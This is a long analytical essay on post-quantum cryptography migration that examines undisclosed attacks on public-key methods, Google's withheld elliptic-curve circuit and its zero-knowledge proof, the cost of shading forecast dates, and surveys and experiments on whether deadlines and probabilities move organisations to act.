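Only a small circle of people knows what the undisclosed weaknesses are, but there are clues. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, in its guidance, tells operators to remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used on websites. Soghoian relates that Valsorda inferred from the choice of methods that there is an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works with ordinary computers. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256.

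Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack beats its designed security level, even when the attack is still impossible in practice. An attack that reduced the work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>100</sup> would count. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people have read too much into the advisories and calls the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government will say whether the findings only weaken some assumptions or defeat a system completely.

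The problem presumably lies in the public-key methods that the new standards replace, because moving to post-quantum cryptography would not fix a weakness in a symmetric cipher. The deadlines Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves are the best evidence that the problem is serious, because both companies know what they found and moving a migration forward by years costs money. They may also want to look responsible, or to show how capable their unreleased models are, but a public statement alone would have achieved either aim for less money.

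Even a modest chance of such an attack changes the calculation. Let p be the chance that a quantum computer breaks the old cryptography by 2035, and q the chance that somebody breaks it without one. If the two are independent, the total is

$$1 - (1-p)(1-q)$$

With Gershteyn and Alber's 17% for p and 10% for q, the total is about 25%. If q reaches 16%, the total passes 30%, and an organisation that would have waited based on their forecast should migrate early, even if its view of quantum computers hasn't changed. Nobody has published an estimate of q, and people who know the findings could make a far better one than outsiders can.

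The two threats also differ in timing. A quantum computer takes years to build, and outsiders can follow at least some of the progress. An attack that exists only on paper could become practical after one further idea, which counting qubits wouldn't predict, and anyone who learned of it could run it on existing hardware. Recorded traffic is at risk in both cases, but the usual reason for changing encryption before signatures may now be weaker. If forging signatures doesn't require a quantum computer, the owner of an old signing key can no longer count on the years needed to build one.

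In *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?*, Lynn (2026) writes for managers of medium-sized companies, who have to decide without any of the details. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells key-management tools, told Lynn that the NSA's language suggests new urgency but that there is "no specific evidence" of a changed timeline. A manager can reasonably raise q after that week, but the announcements contained no news about quantum hardware, and it would be a mistake to treat them as if they did.

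### When the replacement is also in doubt

The simple rule assumes that migrating removes the danger. If there is a chance r that the new cryptography fails in the same period, and that failure costs as much, the benefit shrinks, and migrating early is worth it only when

$$(p - r)L > C$$

With p at 17% and C at 5, r could be as high as 12% before waiting became the better choice.

Doubt about lattices does not make the old methods a safer choice against quantum attacks. Anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run Anthropic's attack could break RSA and elliptic curves using a tiny part of the machine. CIRG makes this point when it recommends continuing the transition. Membrey (2026) argues in *AI and encryption* that the new encryption may be less certain than people hoped, but the old kind is certain to fail once a large enough quantum computer exists. That comparison is sound, although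 Membrey works for ExpressVPN, which sells post-quantum connections, and overstates the odds a little by turning the survey's 28–49% into "up to an almost 50-50 chance".

If someone found a way to break lattice-based encryption with an ordinary computer, the new methods could be less secure than the old ones. The usual protection is a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve method so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG encourages hybrids, and Ivezic reports that NIST's final timetable confirms a way for products with hybrid key exchange to get federal approval.

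But this hybrid would not protect against an improved version of Anthropic's attack, since the attacker would have a quantum computer and could break the elliptic curve too. It would also protect less if the undisclosed finding weakens elliptic curves. A stronger combination would pair ML-KEM with a post-quantum method based on different mathematics, such as error-correcting codes. CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient, and recommends the highest security level that each application can support.

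Valsorda advises using ML-DSA alone for signatures, which saves time but makes more sense where the signatures will be easy to replace. A website can change its certificate within days if ML-DSA fails, but a satellite or a car may have to trust the same key for twenty years, so adding a second scheme is more useful there. According to Johnson, the NSA has so far not announced any plan to move away from ML-KEM despite the doubts about it.

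A rule to migrate as fast as possible can produce systems that are as hard to change as the ones they replace. The alternative is to build systems so that their owners can swap one cryptographic method for another, an approach called cryptographic agility. The NSA asks for this in the same notice in which it demands immediate acceleration, and it wants equipment to have enough spare processing power and memory for later methods. This takes extra design work and will slow the first migration for some devices. A buyer in 2027 should check whether a device can accommodate later methods as well as whether it supports ML-KEM.

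## How does worry about complacency shape what is published?

Most people who publish dates for a code-breaking quantum computer also want their readers to migrate in time, and many fear that a late date will make readers complacent. An organisation is complacent if it delays migration longer than its own estimates of the risk and the work justify. Delay alone doesn't prove complacency, because some organisations can safely wait.

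### When waiting is reasonable

Suppose two companies accept Gershteyn and Alber's forecast, which gives a 10% chance of a machine by about 2032. Both will tolerate a 10% risk that someone forges their signatures, so both need to finish replacing them by the end of 2032. The first company needs three years to do this and the second needs six. If both plan to start at the end of 2029, the second is complacent, because by its own estimates it would be starting three years too late. A critic who expects the machine in 2030 can say that the first company has chosen a bad forecast, but not that it is complacent, since its plan fits the forecast it accepts.

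A company can cheat on the test by setting its budget first and then choosing a forecast that fits. The test therefore works only if the company writes down its estimates before deciding when to start, and changes them only in response to new evidence. A company with no estimates fails the test because it has no basis for its delay.

In *bitcoin and quantum computing*, Narula (2026) makes such a check possible by framing Bitcoin's decision as two questions. The first is how likely a code-breaking quantum computer is, and by when. The second is what drawbacks each way of upgrading would have, given that many users would have to move their coins.

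A reasoned decision to wait also needs revising when the estimates behind it change. a16z crypto argued that public progress did not support claims of a machine before 2030, partly because no existing platform came close to the hundreds of thousands or millions of physical qubits an attack would need. That was a good reason to wait on signatures when the estimates were that high. Oratomic's design has since lowered the figure for ECC-256 to 26,000 atoms, though on hardware that nobody has built. Anyone who still cites the old requirement without checking the new one no longer has a good reason to wait.

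Choices that look complacent in hindsight may have been reasonable when they were made. In a comment under Aaronson's April warning, Gidney noted that Shor published his algorithm in 1994, yet Bitcoin launched with vulnerable signatures in 2009 and Ethereum did the same in 2015. He expects people to look back on such choices as a huge blunder by society as a whole. But he also called many of the individual decisions understandable, since post-quantum methods need more resources and had no standards until 2024. A manufacturer that launches a vulnerable product today can no longer cite the lack of standards as a reason.

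### The 2051 chart

The most detailed complaint about a reassuring date concerns the Quantum Threat Tracker, the program that turns a hardware roadmap into a year for each attack. Its developers used a chart in which RSA-2048 is broken in 2051 on the project's GitHub page and in their LinkedIn launch posts. In *Quantum Threat Tracker (QTT) Review Praising the Tool Questioning the Demo*, Ivezic reports seeing the chart in a session for the board of one of the world's 500 largest companies, and says it was already circulating in other board presentations as evidence that "experts at the University of Edinburgh say we have 25 years".

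Ivezic sells migration advice and forecasts a machine around 2030, so a popular chart with a date of 2051 is bad for business. But the review praises the program and finds nothing wrong with its calculations. Ivezic objects that security managers rarely have time to change the program's settings, so they mistake the example for a forecast. The developers could have labelled the chart as an example or told readers to enter their own assumptions before quoting it.

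The defence of the 2051 date is that it was never a forecast. NESO calls the program a "proof-of-concept demonstrator" and says its timelines assume a given hardware roadmap, which the user can replace. Ivezic accepts this and suspects that newer inputs would move the date to the early 2030s.

The developers' descriptions weaken that defence. The *Quantum Threat Tracker documentation* describes reports "predicting when cryptographic systems might become vulnerable". Cambridge Consultants' *Cybersecurity tools to enable a resilient and secure post-quantum energy network* (2025) promotes the program and a companion tool as usable by people with no understanding of quantum computing, who would find it hard to judge whether a default roadmap is reasonable. Still, the developers don't seem to have wanted anyone to relax. The same article tells energy companies to work to the NCSC's time frame,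 which runs to 2031, and Cambridge Consultants also sells migration advice, so it had no commercial reason to publish a late date.

The board would have misread the chart even if 2051 were a good forecast. An organisation that needs eight years to migrate and has secrets that must be kept for ten has to start in 2033, 18 years before the machine arrives. At the end of 2026, it would have seven years left before it had to start, rather than the 25 until the machine arrives. Ivezic does not name a company that postponed its migration because of the chart, so the chart's effect on actual plans is unknown.

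Ivezic's review overcorrects. It says that the average expert expects RSA to be broken in the early to mid-2030s, but Mosca and Piani's latest survey puts the odds of this happening within ten years below half, even though those odds are the highest the survey has recorded. The review also cites the EU's 2030 deadline and the NCSC's 2031 deadline as signs of a consensus about when a quantum computer will break encryption, but both are deadlines for finishing migration. Replacing 2051 with this supposed consensus would give readers a more useful date for planning, but still a wrong idea of what experts believe.

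### Beliefs, worst cases and prompts

A published date may be the one the author expects, the worst case they think worth preparing for, or an attempt to prompt readers to act. Ivezic suggests that some companies and cryptographers "highlight the soonest plausible date" to motivate action. This is legitimate if they label the date that way, but if they present it as the expected date, readers can't tell how seriously to take it.

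One way to tell whether a published date is a forecast, a worst case or a prompt to act is to ask what would make the author change it. Ivezic moved from 2032 to 2030 after a better algorithm, better error correction and a new IBM roadmap appeared in 2025, as we would expect if the date were a forecast. Shaw calls April 2029 a worst case, so that date need not change if a new forecast makes the machine more likely in 2032. A date meant as a prompt would change when readers started or stopped paying attention, regardless of technical progress.

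The best-known prompt to act is a countdown clock. In March 2022 the Cloud Security Alliance (2022), a non-profit that promotes good security practice in cloud computing, began counting down to 14 April 2030, the date by which it "estimates" that a quantum computer will be able to break present-day security. The Alliance presents the date as its belief, but it also uses the clock to prompt action, calling it a reminder that the threat is imminent. The announcement gives no method, probability or reason for choosing 2030.

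No forecast of this kind could be accurate to the day, but a countdown clock needs a specific date. The choice of 14 April may be symbolic, since it is World Quantum Day. The announcement also recommends quantum key distribution, a way of sharing keys with quantum signals, and quotes a co-chair of the alliance's working group who worked for ID Quantique, which sells the technology.

By late 2026, some well-informed people had reached similar dates by other reasoning. Ivezic says 2030, and the hardware specialists whom Aaronson trusts think a quantum computer that can break encryption ought to be possible by around 2029. If they are right, the clock's date will prove about right too, though the announcement didn't explain why it would. Drake gives a 10% chance of such a machine by 2030, and on that estimate the clock will probably reach zero without one.

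Headlines can turn an author's cautious statement into an early forecast. Aaronson openly passed on the specialists' view as a warning, and added that they might be too optimistic. MindStudio's *Scott Aaronson's Quantum Warning* (2026) carried the headline "The World's Top Skeptic Now Says Crypto-Breaking Computers Arrive by 2029". This attributes the specialists' view to Aaronson and presents something that ought to be possible as something that will happen. It also calls him a sceptic, although he has been confident for decades that quantum computers can work in principle.

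In November 2025, Aaronson (2026, a blog archive that opens with *Before we start on quantum*) wrote of a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election. He later explained that factoring 15 would count, and that "live possibility" meant little more than that he couldn't confidently rule it out. By then, people on Twitter had presented the remark as a sceptic giving in and as good news for IonQ's shares. The remark would have been harder to misuse, though perhaps less likely to spread, if it had given a probability and described the machine.

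### What shading a date can cost

An author who thinks readers are too slow has an obvious temptation. Suppose the author expects a code-breaking machine in 2036. Readers start work five years before whatever date they see, but replacing their signatures takes ten years. They therefore finish in

$$\text{published date} - 5 + 10$$

If the author publishes 2036, organizations start migrating in 2031 and finish in 2041, five years too late. If the author publishes 2031, they start in 2026 and finish in 2036, just in time, so the false date seems to help everyone.

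But readers who started in 2026 are only halfway through their migration when 2031 arrives and no quantum computer breaks encryption. A finance director who approved the work because of that date now has a reason to cut its budget, though five years of work remain. Readers who hadn't started have learned that the author's dates are five years too early.

The author then repeats the warning with the honest date of 2036. The remaining readers add five years and plan for 2041, so they start in 2036 and finish in 2046. Because of the first false date, they finish ten years late instead of five. If readers had suspected the shading from the start, the author would have had to publish 2026 to get the same effect.

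The author could instead publish the honest date together with the true length of the work.

| What the author publishes | Readers start | Readers finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 2031 | 2041 |
| 2031 | 2026 | 2036 |
| 2036, and migration takes ten years | 2026 | 2036 |
| 2036, after a false alarm in 2031 | 2036 | 2046 |

The honest version works as well as the false one because the readers' mistake was to allow five years for a migration that takes ten. They can check the ten years against their own systems and suppliers, but few of them can check a date for the machine. The honest version also suits readers with shorter migrations. A company that needs only three years can start in 2033, while a false date of 2031 would make it finish five years earlier than necessary.

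This assumes that readers believe the second number. Some will read only the date, or reject the ten years as a vendor's exaggeration, and the false date would have made those readers start earlier. Experiments could measure how much readers discount warnings after a false alarm, but an author who publishes a false date has to hope that the discount is small and that nobody finds out.

An author can also mention 2031 honestly by publishing the chance of a code-breaking machine by then beside the central date of 2036. If that chance is 10%, cautious organisations have a reason to hurry. If 2031 passes without one, the forecast has not failed, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance. A migration deadline such as Google's is another honest way to encourage action, though Ivezic's use of government deadlines shows how easily readers mistake a deadline for a forecast.

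False alarms can also harm people who didn't raise them. Aaronson spent years arguing against exaggerated claims for quantum computers. In *Before we start on quantum*, he compares himself to a villager who tells his neighbours for twenty years that he hasn't seen a wolf. When he finally sees one and says so, they accuse him of crying wolf. An author who publishes honest dates may therefore still be blamed for other people's false alarms, because many readers don't remember who said what.

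### Google's hidden circuit

Some researchers worry that a warning will help attackers as well as alert defenders. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes how Gidney found a way, about a year earlier, to make quantum attacks on elliptic curves ten times more efficient. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". The concern was that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not be able to replace their cryptography in time if a capable quantum computer came soon. Gidney doesn't say who objected. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports a harsher account from Drake, one of his co-authors, who said that censorship-related pressure had kept the result unpublished. Gidney recalls that it wasn't hard to persuade him to accept a compromise.

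As a compromise, Babbush and colleagues published estimates of the resources needed for the attack but hid the method. They wanted the estimates to be public because people who overestimate the size of the machine required may adopt a "wait-and-see" attitude. Readers would otherwise have had to trust Google's figures without seeing the circuit, so the team used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

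The proof covers point addition, the step that accounts for most of the attack's cost, and works roughly as follows:

1. A public program takes the secret circuit as its input and uses the circuit's own data to generate about 9,000 random tests. The designers therefore can't choose easy tests in advance.
2. The program checks that the circuit adds points correctly in the tests, counts its qubits and Toffoli gates, and accepts it only if both counts are below stated limits.
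3. Other software produces a short proof that the program accepted the circuit. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

The limits for the smaller version were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. A complete attack needs 28 additions, each with three table lookups of about 2<sup>16</sup> gates, so the total is

$$28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 3 \times 65{,}536) \approx 81 \text{ million}$$

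which fits within the published limit of 90 million.

The day after publication, cryptographers on pqc-forum were already asking about independent review. Ivezic, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, answered on 2 April that for this kind of claim Google's proof was arguably better than peer review. Two weeks later, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) announced a proof with better figures than Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits had forged it by exploiting bugs in Google's software, and had no better circuit. The forged proof even claimed an attack with no Toffoli gates. This showed that relying on Google's proof also meant relying on the code that checked it. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

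The secret lasted two months before André Schrottenloher worked it out. Google's researchers had already described the main trick in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, in which multiplication is also much of the computation. Gidney writes that they knew a reader only had to "put two and two together".

The trick concerns division, which a circuit needs to add points on the curve. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding common divisors, and keeps a compact record of its steps. It then replays those steps on a second pair of numbers to get the result. Splitting the work this way saves memory and several multiplications. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, his smaller version needs 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, which is slightly more qubits than Google's but fewer gates. Like earlier researchers,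 he published his code so that others could reproduce the result. He declined to discuss Google's reasons for secrecy.

Schrottenloher's circuit did more than the proof to settle doubts about Google's figures, because other specialists can inspect and improve it. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, welcomed it for this reason and, in a large change from April, concluded that hiding a design while publishing its resource requirements was a contradiction.

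### The case for and against secrecy

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes after an embargo, so that users can install a repair. Google's Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, extended this practice to quantum attacks after talks with the US government, and urged other teams to do the same. They also had a reason to offer a proof, since an unsupported claim that Bitcoin is about to fail could itself damage confidence in the currency. Babbush and colleagues add that embargoes normally last a few months, but often longer when a flaw is hard to repair.

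Withholding an attack circuit is useful only if it stays secret until the encryption it threatens has been replaced. Replacing elliptic curves will take until at least the end of the decade, but Google's circuit was no longer secret by June. Valsorda had correctly predicted this in April, calling it certain that others would rederive the circuit and improve on it before anyone had the hardware to run it. Valsorda attributed the decision to withhold the circuit to physicists working outside their own field, which is a little unfair to a team that included Dan Boneh, a leading cryptographer.

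Gidney now agrees that "We should just publish openly". One of his reasons is that refusing to share a solution attracts attention, and he says that Google's paper led directly to a public contest to improve the circuit. Another is that researchers work differently once they know a solution exists, because they no longer worry that they are wasting their time. A commenter on Aaronson's post about the Google paper recalled that in 2017 somebody announced an attack on a conventional cryptosystem without the details, and an outsider reconstructed it within a week. Gidney's last reason is that criminals and governments can learn from a proof exactly whom to threaten if they want the method.

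Secrecy would be easier to defend if a machine were almost ready, because even two months of it might matter. Gidney puts the chance of a code-breaking machine within years above 10% but below 50%, so this argument isn't absurd. The same argument would also justify hiding much more than one circuit, including the general methods that let Schrottenloher find it.

When Aaronson heard about Google's plan, he thought again of Frisch and Peierls, who kept their 1940 estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb out of the journals. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because Google published its estimate. Hiding it would have kept defenders as well as attackers ignorant. Security specialists whom Aaronson respects also objected that decades of experience favour publication. They told him that if the news terrified people who still used vulnerable systems, perhaps that needed to happen.

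### What silence does to public timelines

While an improved estimate goes unpublished, public forecasts give too late a date for when encryption will be broken. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine able to break ECC-256 could be nearly 20 times smaller than earlier estimates suggested, though the comparison is rough because the older estimate assumed different hardware. If the number of qubits doubles every 18 months, a twentyfold reduction brings the date forward by about six and a half years. Anyone who forecast the date in early 2026 used the old figure, although Gidney had found the main improvement months before. Pressure was only one cause of the delay, since Gidney says that he often takes months to write up a result. Even an ordinary delay in publishing can put a planner's forecast off by years.

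A policy of silence also makes a quiet year less informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody finds a major improvement in a given year. If researchers publish everything, a year without a paper means that there was no improvement. If they withhold half of what they find, the chance of a hidden improvement after a quiet year is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

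If researchers withhold everything, outsiders learn nothing from a quiet year, so their estimate stays at 50%. A manager who wants to wait can then point to the lack of news, a vendor can hint at secret breakthroughs, and nobody can show that either is wrong.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed even less in December than Google had. Google published the size of the quantum computer its attack needed, but the AI companies have not said how much computing theirs would take, so organisations have no figure to use in recalculating their own deadlines. The AI companies may have had a better reason for secrecy than Google, since their findings may not depend on a quantum computer.

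## Do explicit dates make organisations act?

A published date is useful only if somebody acts on it. Evidence that organisations do would have to show that, after a date was published, they changed their budgets, their inventories of where they use the old cryptography, or the cryptography they have installed. The change would also have to be more than new standards, new regulations or automatic software updates can explain. Hardly any published evidence meets both conditions, but experiments on individuals, surveys and measurements of web traffic each supply part of an answer.

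The kind of date also matters. Drake's 50% by 2032 is a forecast, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule. The 2030 deadline in the US executive order binds federal agencies, while Google's 2029 date is only an example to other companies. If a bank replaces its encryption because a regulator orders it to, that is evidence that regulation works, but not that forecasts do, unless a forecast persuaded the regulator.

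### Deadlines and procrastination

In the best-known experiment on deadlines, published in 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch gave people three weeks to find mistakes in three texts. Participants earned 10 cents for each mistake they found and lost a dollar for each day a text was late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another set its own, and a third only had to finish everything by the end of the three weeks. The first group did best, and the result became a standard argument for imposing deadlines on people who procrastinate.

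The earlier finding did not hold up when Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment with 124 people at twice the pay, in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*. The deadlines made no measurable difference to the number of mistakes found, the days late or the money earned. The F statistics, which compare the differences between the groups' averages with the variation within each group, were 0.18, 0.35 and 0.22, far below the roughly 3.07 needed for significance. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier gave much the same results.

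The replication has limits. Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct the tasks because the original researchers could not supply their instructions. They chose the number of participants to detect effects as large as the original ones, so they could easily have missed small ones. More than half of the participants also failed to submit all three texts, whereas everyone in the original study reportedly finished.

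In two other experiments that Hyndman and Bisin describe, deadlines made things worse. In one, people could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% of those without weekly targets managed it, compared with about 40% of those who also had to meet weekly targets. In the other, people with strict deadlines put the work off until shortly before each one, misjudged how hard it was and ran out of time. A company could fail in the same way if it started four years before a 2035 deadline and then discovered that its migration would take eight years.

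In the experiment, intermediate deadlines did get people to hand in work earlier, though not to do it better. Finishing early brought them no reward, but finishing a migration early leaves fewer messages exposed.

All these deadlines came with a penalty or a lost payment, so they resemble regulations more than forecasts.

### Deadlines that fall this year

Dates may do more to get people started. Tu and Soman (2012), in *The Effect of Duration Markers on the Decision to Commence a Task*, studied 295 farmers in rural India who were offered a savings account. The account paid a 20% bonus on savings if it held at least 5,000 rupees within six months. Farmers offered the account in June had until December, and those offered it in July had until January. Of the 159 farmers with a December deadline, 49 (31%) opened an account on the spot, compared with 11 of the 136 (8%) with a January deadline.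 Tu and Soman suggest that people treat a deadline in the current year as part of the present and one in the next year as something for later.

The two groups also heard the offer in different months, and a farmer may have less time or money to spare in July than in June. A follow-up with 100 students avoids most of this problem. They imagined a four-hour job due in five days and rated when they would start, from 1 (definitely now) to 9 (definitely later). The average was 3.6 for a deadline of 29 April and 3.8 for 30 April, but 6.1 for both 1 May and 2 May. A gradual loss of urgency would not produce such a jump at the end of the month, but the students never had to do the job.

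If this carries over to companies, a deadline in 2030 or 2035 is unlikely to make anyone start in 2026. A manager would do better to turn it into a task due this financial year, such as listing every product that uses RSA. However, none of these experiments tested a deadline several years away. Tu and Soman also counted only the farmers who opened an account, not those who went on to save 5,000 rupees. Opening an account is easier than saving the money, just as setting up a committee on quantum security is easier than replacing the encryption.

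### Ranges, probabilities and false alarms

Some publishers may fear that readers will distrust a forecast that admits uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a number, such as the 1,484,000 unemployed in Britain. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence.

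The difference between 4.5 and 4.3 could be chance. But when van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, the range lowered trust slightly, and the sentence lowered it nearly four times as much. The fifth experiment put a range into a real article on the BBC News website, and the 1,531 readers who took part trusted the number about equally with and without the range.

These numbers described the present rather than a future event like the arrival of a quantum computer, and a range of 5% either way is far narrower than Project Eleven's 2030 to 2042. But another of the experiments used a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and including that wide range did not significantly reduce trust, while giving the range alone did. This is an argument for publishing a range together with a central estimate, which is missing from Mosca and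 Piani's headline figure of 28–49%.

A reader can trust a number and still do nothing about it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, looked at decisions instead. Their participants, 354 students, played a company that salts a town's roads. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), salting cost $1,000 a day and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, salting pays when the chance of frost is above

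$$\frac{1{,}000}{5{,}000} = 20\%$$

LeClerc and Joslyn gave some students advice from a computer program and varied how often its frost warnings were false alarms. Adding the probability of frost made students more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. It helped more than reducing false alarms did.

With such a low threshold, even good advice produces many false alarms. When the program warned at the right threshold, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt proved unnecessary. When 38 of 56 were unnecessary, students followed its advice less often and earned less. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly below the normal level made no significant difference, and a very low rate led to worse decisions, presumably because the program then failed to warn of some frosts.

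The same problem applies to warnings about quantum computers. Gershteyn and Alber put the chance of a machine that can break encryption by about 2032 at 10%. A company that acts on any risk above 5% should act on that, even though there is a 90% chance that no such machine will exist by then. The students also lost only a moderate amount of trust, which suggests that one false alarm might not make readers add five years to every later date, as the earlier example supposed. But the students saw dozens of warnings and soon learned whether each was right. A company may see only one countdown expire in a decade, and nobody knows how it would react.

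Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether it is better to give people a probability or tell them what to do. In their first study, 240 students each decided 100 times whether to pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The loss happened half the time on average, so the best habit was to take the risk if the cost was 75 and to pay if it was 25. Recommendations were better at keeping students to this habit, while probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when the odds in a particular round justified doing so. This was partly because false alarms weakened the effect of recommendations more. Giving students both achieved most of the benefit of each.

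This suggests telling a company that keeps putting off its migration to "start now, because there is a one-in-six chance of a machine by 2035" rather than just "start now". In a second study, a general explanation of how the experts had arrived at their advice did little to help the students, who needed the number itself.

### From students to companies

These results apply only partly to organisations. The findings on ranges and probabilities probably apply to the opinion an individual director forms after reading a forecast, but the company's decision also depends on its budget, its suppliers and the other directors. A company may also start early and still miss a deadline because it is waiting for a supplier, whereas a student who misses one has usually put off a dull task.

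Companies can also make a deadline work better than it did in the laboratory, for example by writing it into a contract or linking a manager's bonus to it. But the manager who sets a 2035 deadline may leave long before then, whereas none of the participants in these experiments could hand the task to a successor.

Another of Tu and Soman's experiments suggests that it matters whose task it is. Students rated how close a dental appointment four days away felt, from 1 (extremely close) to 9 (extremely far). Their own appointment felt closer when it fell in the same week (4.6) than when it fell in the next one (6.4). When the appointment was a bus driver's, the change of week made no significant difference. Many executives may think of post-quantum cryptography as someone else's task. In IBM's *Secure the post-quantum future*, a survey with the Cloud Security Alliance, 62% believed that their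 vendors would handle the transition.

### What organisations say

Surveys find that far more organisations discuss the problem than have done much about it. IBM, which sells quantum-safe services, published its survey results in October 2025. *The Quantum Execution Gap* (2026) is by DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, the signed files that websites and devices use to prove their identity. *Fujitsu Surveyed 300 Executives. Cryptography Finished Last* (Ivezic, 2026) reviews a survey for Fujitsu, which builds quantum computers. The UK government paid for Cambridge Consultants' *Regulator and Industry Perspectives on the Current Plan for PQC Transition* (2025), which covers energy, finance, health care, telecoms and transport.

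| Survey | Sample | Awareness | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, October 2025 | 750 executives in 28 countries | 73% say business and technology leaders work closely on a strategy | 19% have near-term goals, 30% have an inventory |
| DigiCert, May 2026 | 1,001 IT and security decision-makers in the US, UK and Australia | 85% expect current encryption to fail within ten years | 44% have an inventory, 7% have converted most certificates |
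| Fujitsu, March 2026 | 300 senior executives in six countries | 96% expect to benefit from quantum computing | 29% are adjusting their security |
| Cambridge Consultants, March 2025 | 21 interviews and an online survey in the UK | about half expect the threat within ten years | many do not treat it as a high priority |

The figures for action may still be too high. In IBM's survey, 70% said they already had a programme for cryptographic agility, but only 30% had an inventory. A company that doesn't know where it uses cryptography will struggle to replace it quickly, so many of these programmes have probably done little practical work. IBM's average readiness score rose from 21 out of 100 in 2023 to 25 in 2025. NIST published its standards between those two surveys, which could explain the whole increase even if forecasts had no effect.

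DigiCert's figures come closest to measuring complacency, because they include the respondents' own estimates. Half expect current encryption to fail within five years, and most think that installing the replacement throughout their organisation will take three to five. Anyone who holds both views has to start within two years, and perhaps immediately. Yet 56% have no inventory. Even if the two groups overlap as little as possible, at least

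$$50\% + 56\% - 100\% = 6\%$$

of respondents expect encryption to fail within five years and have no inventory. If the two answers are unrelated, the share is 28%. DigiCert did not publish the overlap, so the true figure could be either, or higher still.

An early date has not been enough for these respondents. When asked about their biggest challenge, 26% named the complexity of old systems, 19% the effect on performance and 19% the budget. Only 8% named a lack of executive support, and 3% did not know where to start. A more alarming forecast might free up some money, but it would not make old systems, such as those for payments, less complex.

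An explicit date might still get more companies to make an inventory, which can be quick with the right tools. IBM reports that its IT department scanned 47.6 million lines of code in a few hours and found 3,943 problems to fix. However, IBM sells the tool it used, and purchased products are harder to scan if the supplier keeps the code secret. Even so, many companies without an inventory could begin with the code they own.

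Ivezic uses the Fujitsu survey to argue that executives are already behind official timetables, since all six countries surveyed have published migration dates. At least one timetable, Singapore's final one, came out after the survey. Also, the 67% whom Fujitsu describes as waiting to see were answering about quantum computing in general, and a retailer can reasonably wait to buy a quantum computer while replacing its cryptography. The more relevant figure is the 29% who are adjusting their security, which was the least common of ten kinds of preparation. Because no country without a timetable took part, the survey can't show whether timetables raised that figure.

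Researchers who ask what would make organisations act are usually told that an order would. In Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline 2025* (2025), the executives, mostly from financial institutions, all agreed that clear directives from regulators would trigger immediate action, but their guesses about when those directives would come ranged from one year to five. The UK regulators Cambridge Consultants interviewed expected legislation to be the strongest driver.

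These are predictions about the respondents' own behaviour, and banks are used to obeying regulators. Other answers were less consistent. Nearly 60% of Cambridge Consultants' survey respondents chose standing out from competitors among their top three reasons to migrate, but its interviewees rarely mentioned this. The study could serve as a baseline because its fieldwork ended just before the UK published its target dates. Asking the same questions again would show what has changed, but not how much of the change the dates caused.

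Some organisations say they are waiting for proof. IT Pro's *Post-quantum cryptography is now top of mind for cybersecurity leaders* reports that 82% of organisations surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini said a confirmed breakthrough in quantum computing would make the matter more urgent. Julio Padilha, head of information security for Volkswagen and Audi in South America, said, "People don't believe it will happen until it happens." The survey covered 1,000 organisations with annual revenues of at least $1 billion, according to Sogeti, a part of Capgemini. Companies of that size have many systems to replace, so proof of a breakthrough would probably come too late for them.

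### What organisations have installed

Web traffic seems to tell a much better story. Post-quantum encryption protected 57% of the requests reaching Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The figures include requests from automated programs. But they say little about what website owners have decided, because most of the change can happen without them:

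1. A browser maker sends out an update that adds a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key.
2. Cloudflare, which stands between visitors and the websites of its customers, switches on the same method for every site it serves.
3. When someone visits a site, the browser lists the methods it supports, and Cloudflare's server picks the post-quantum one.

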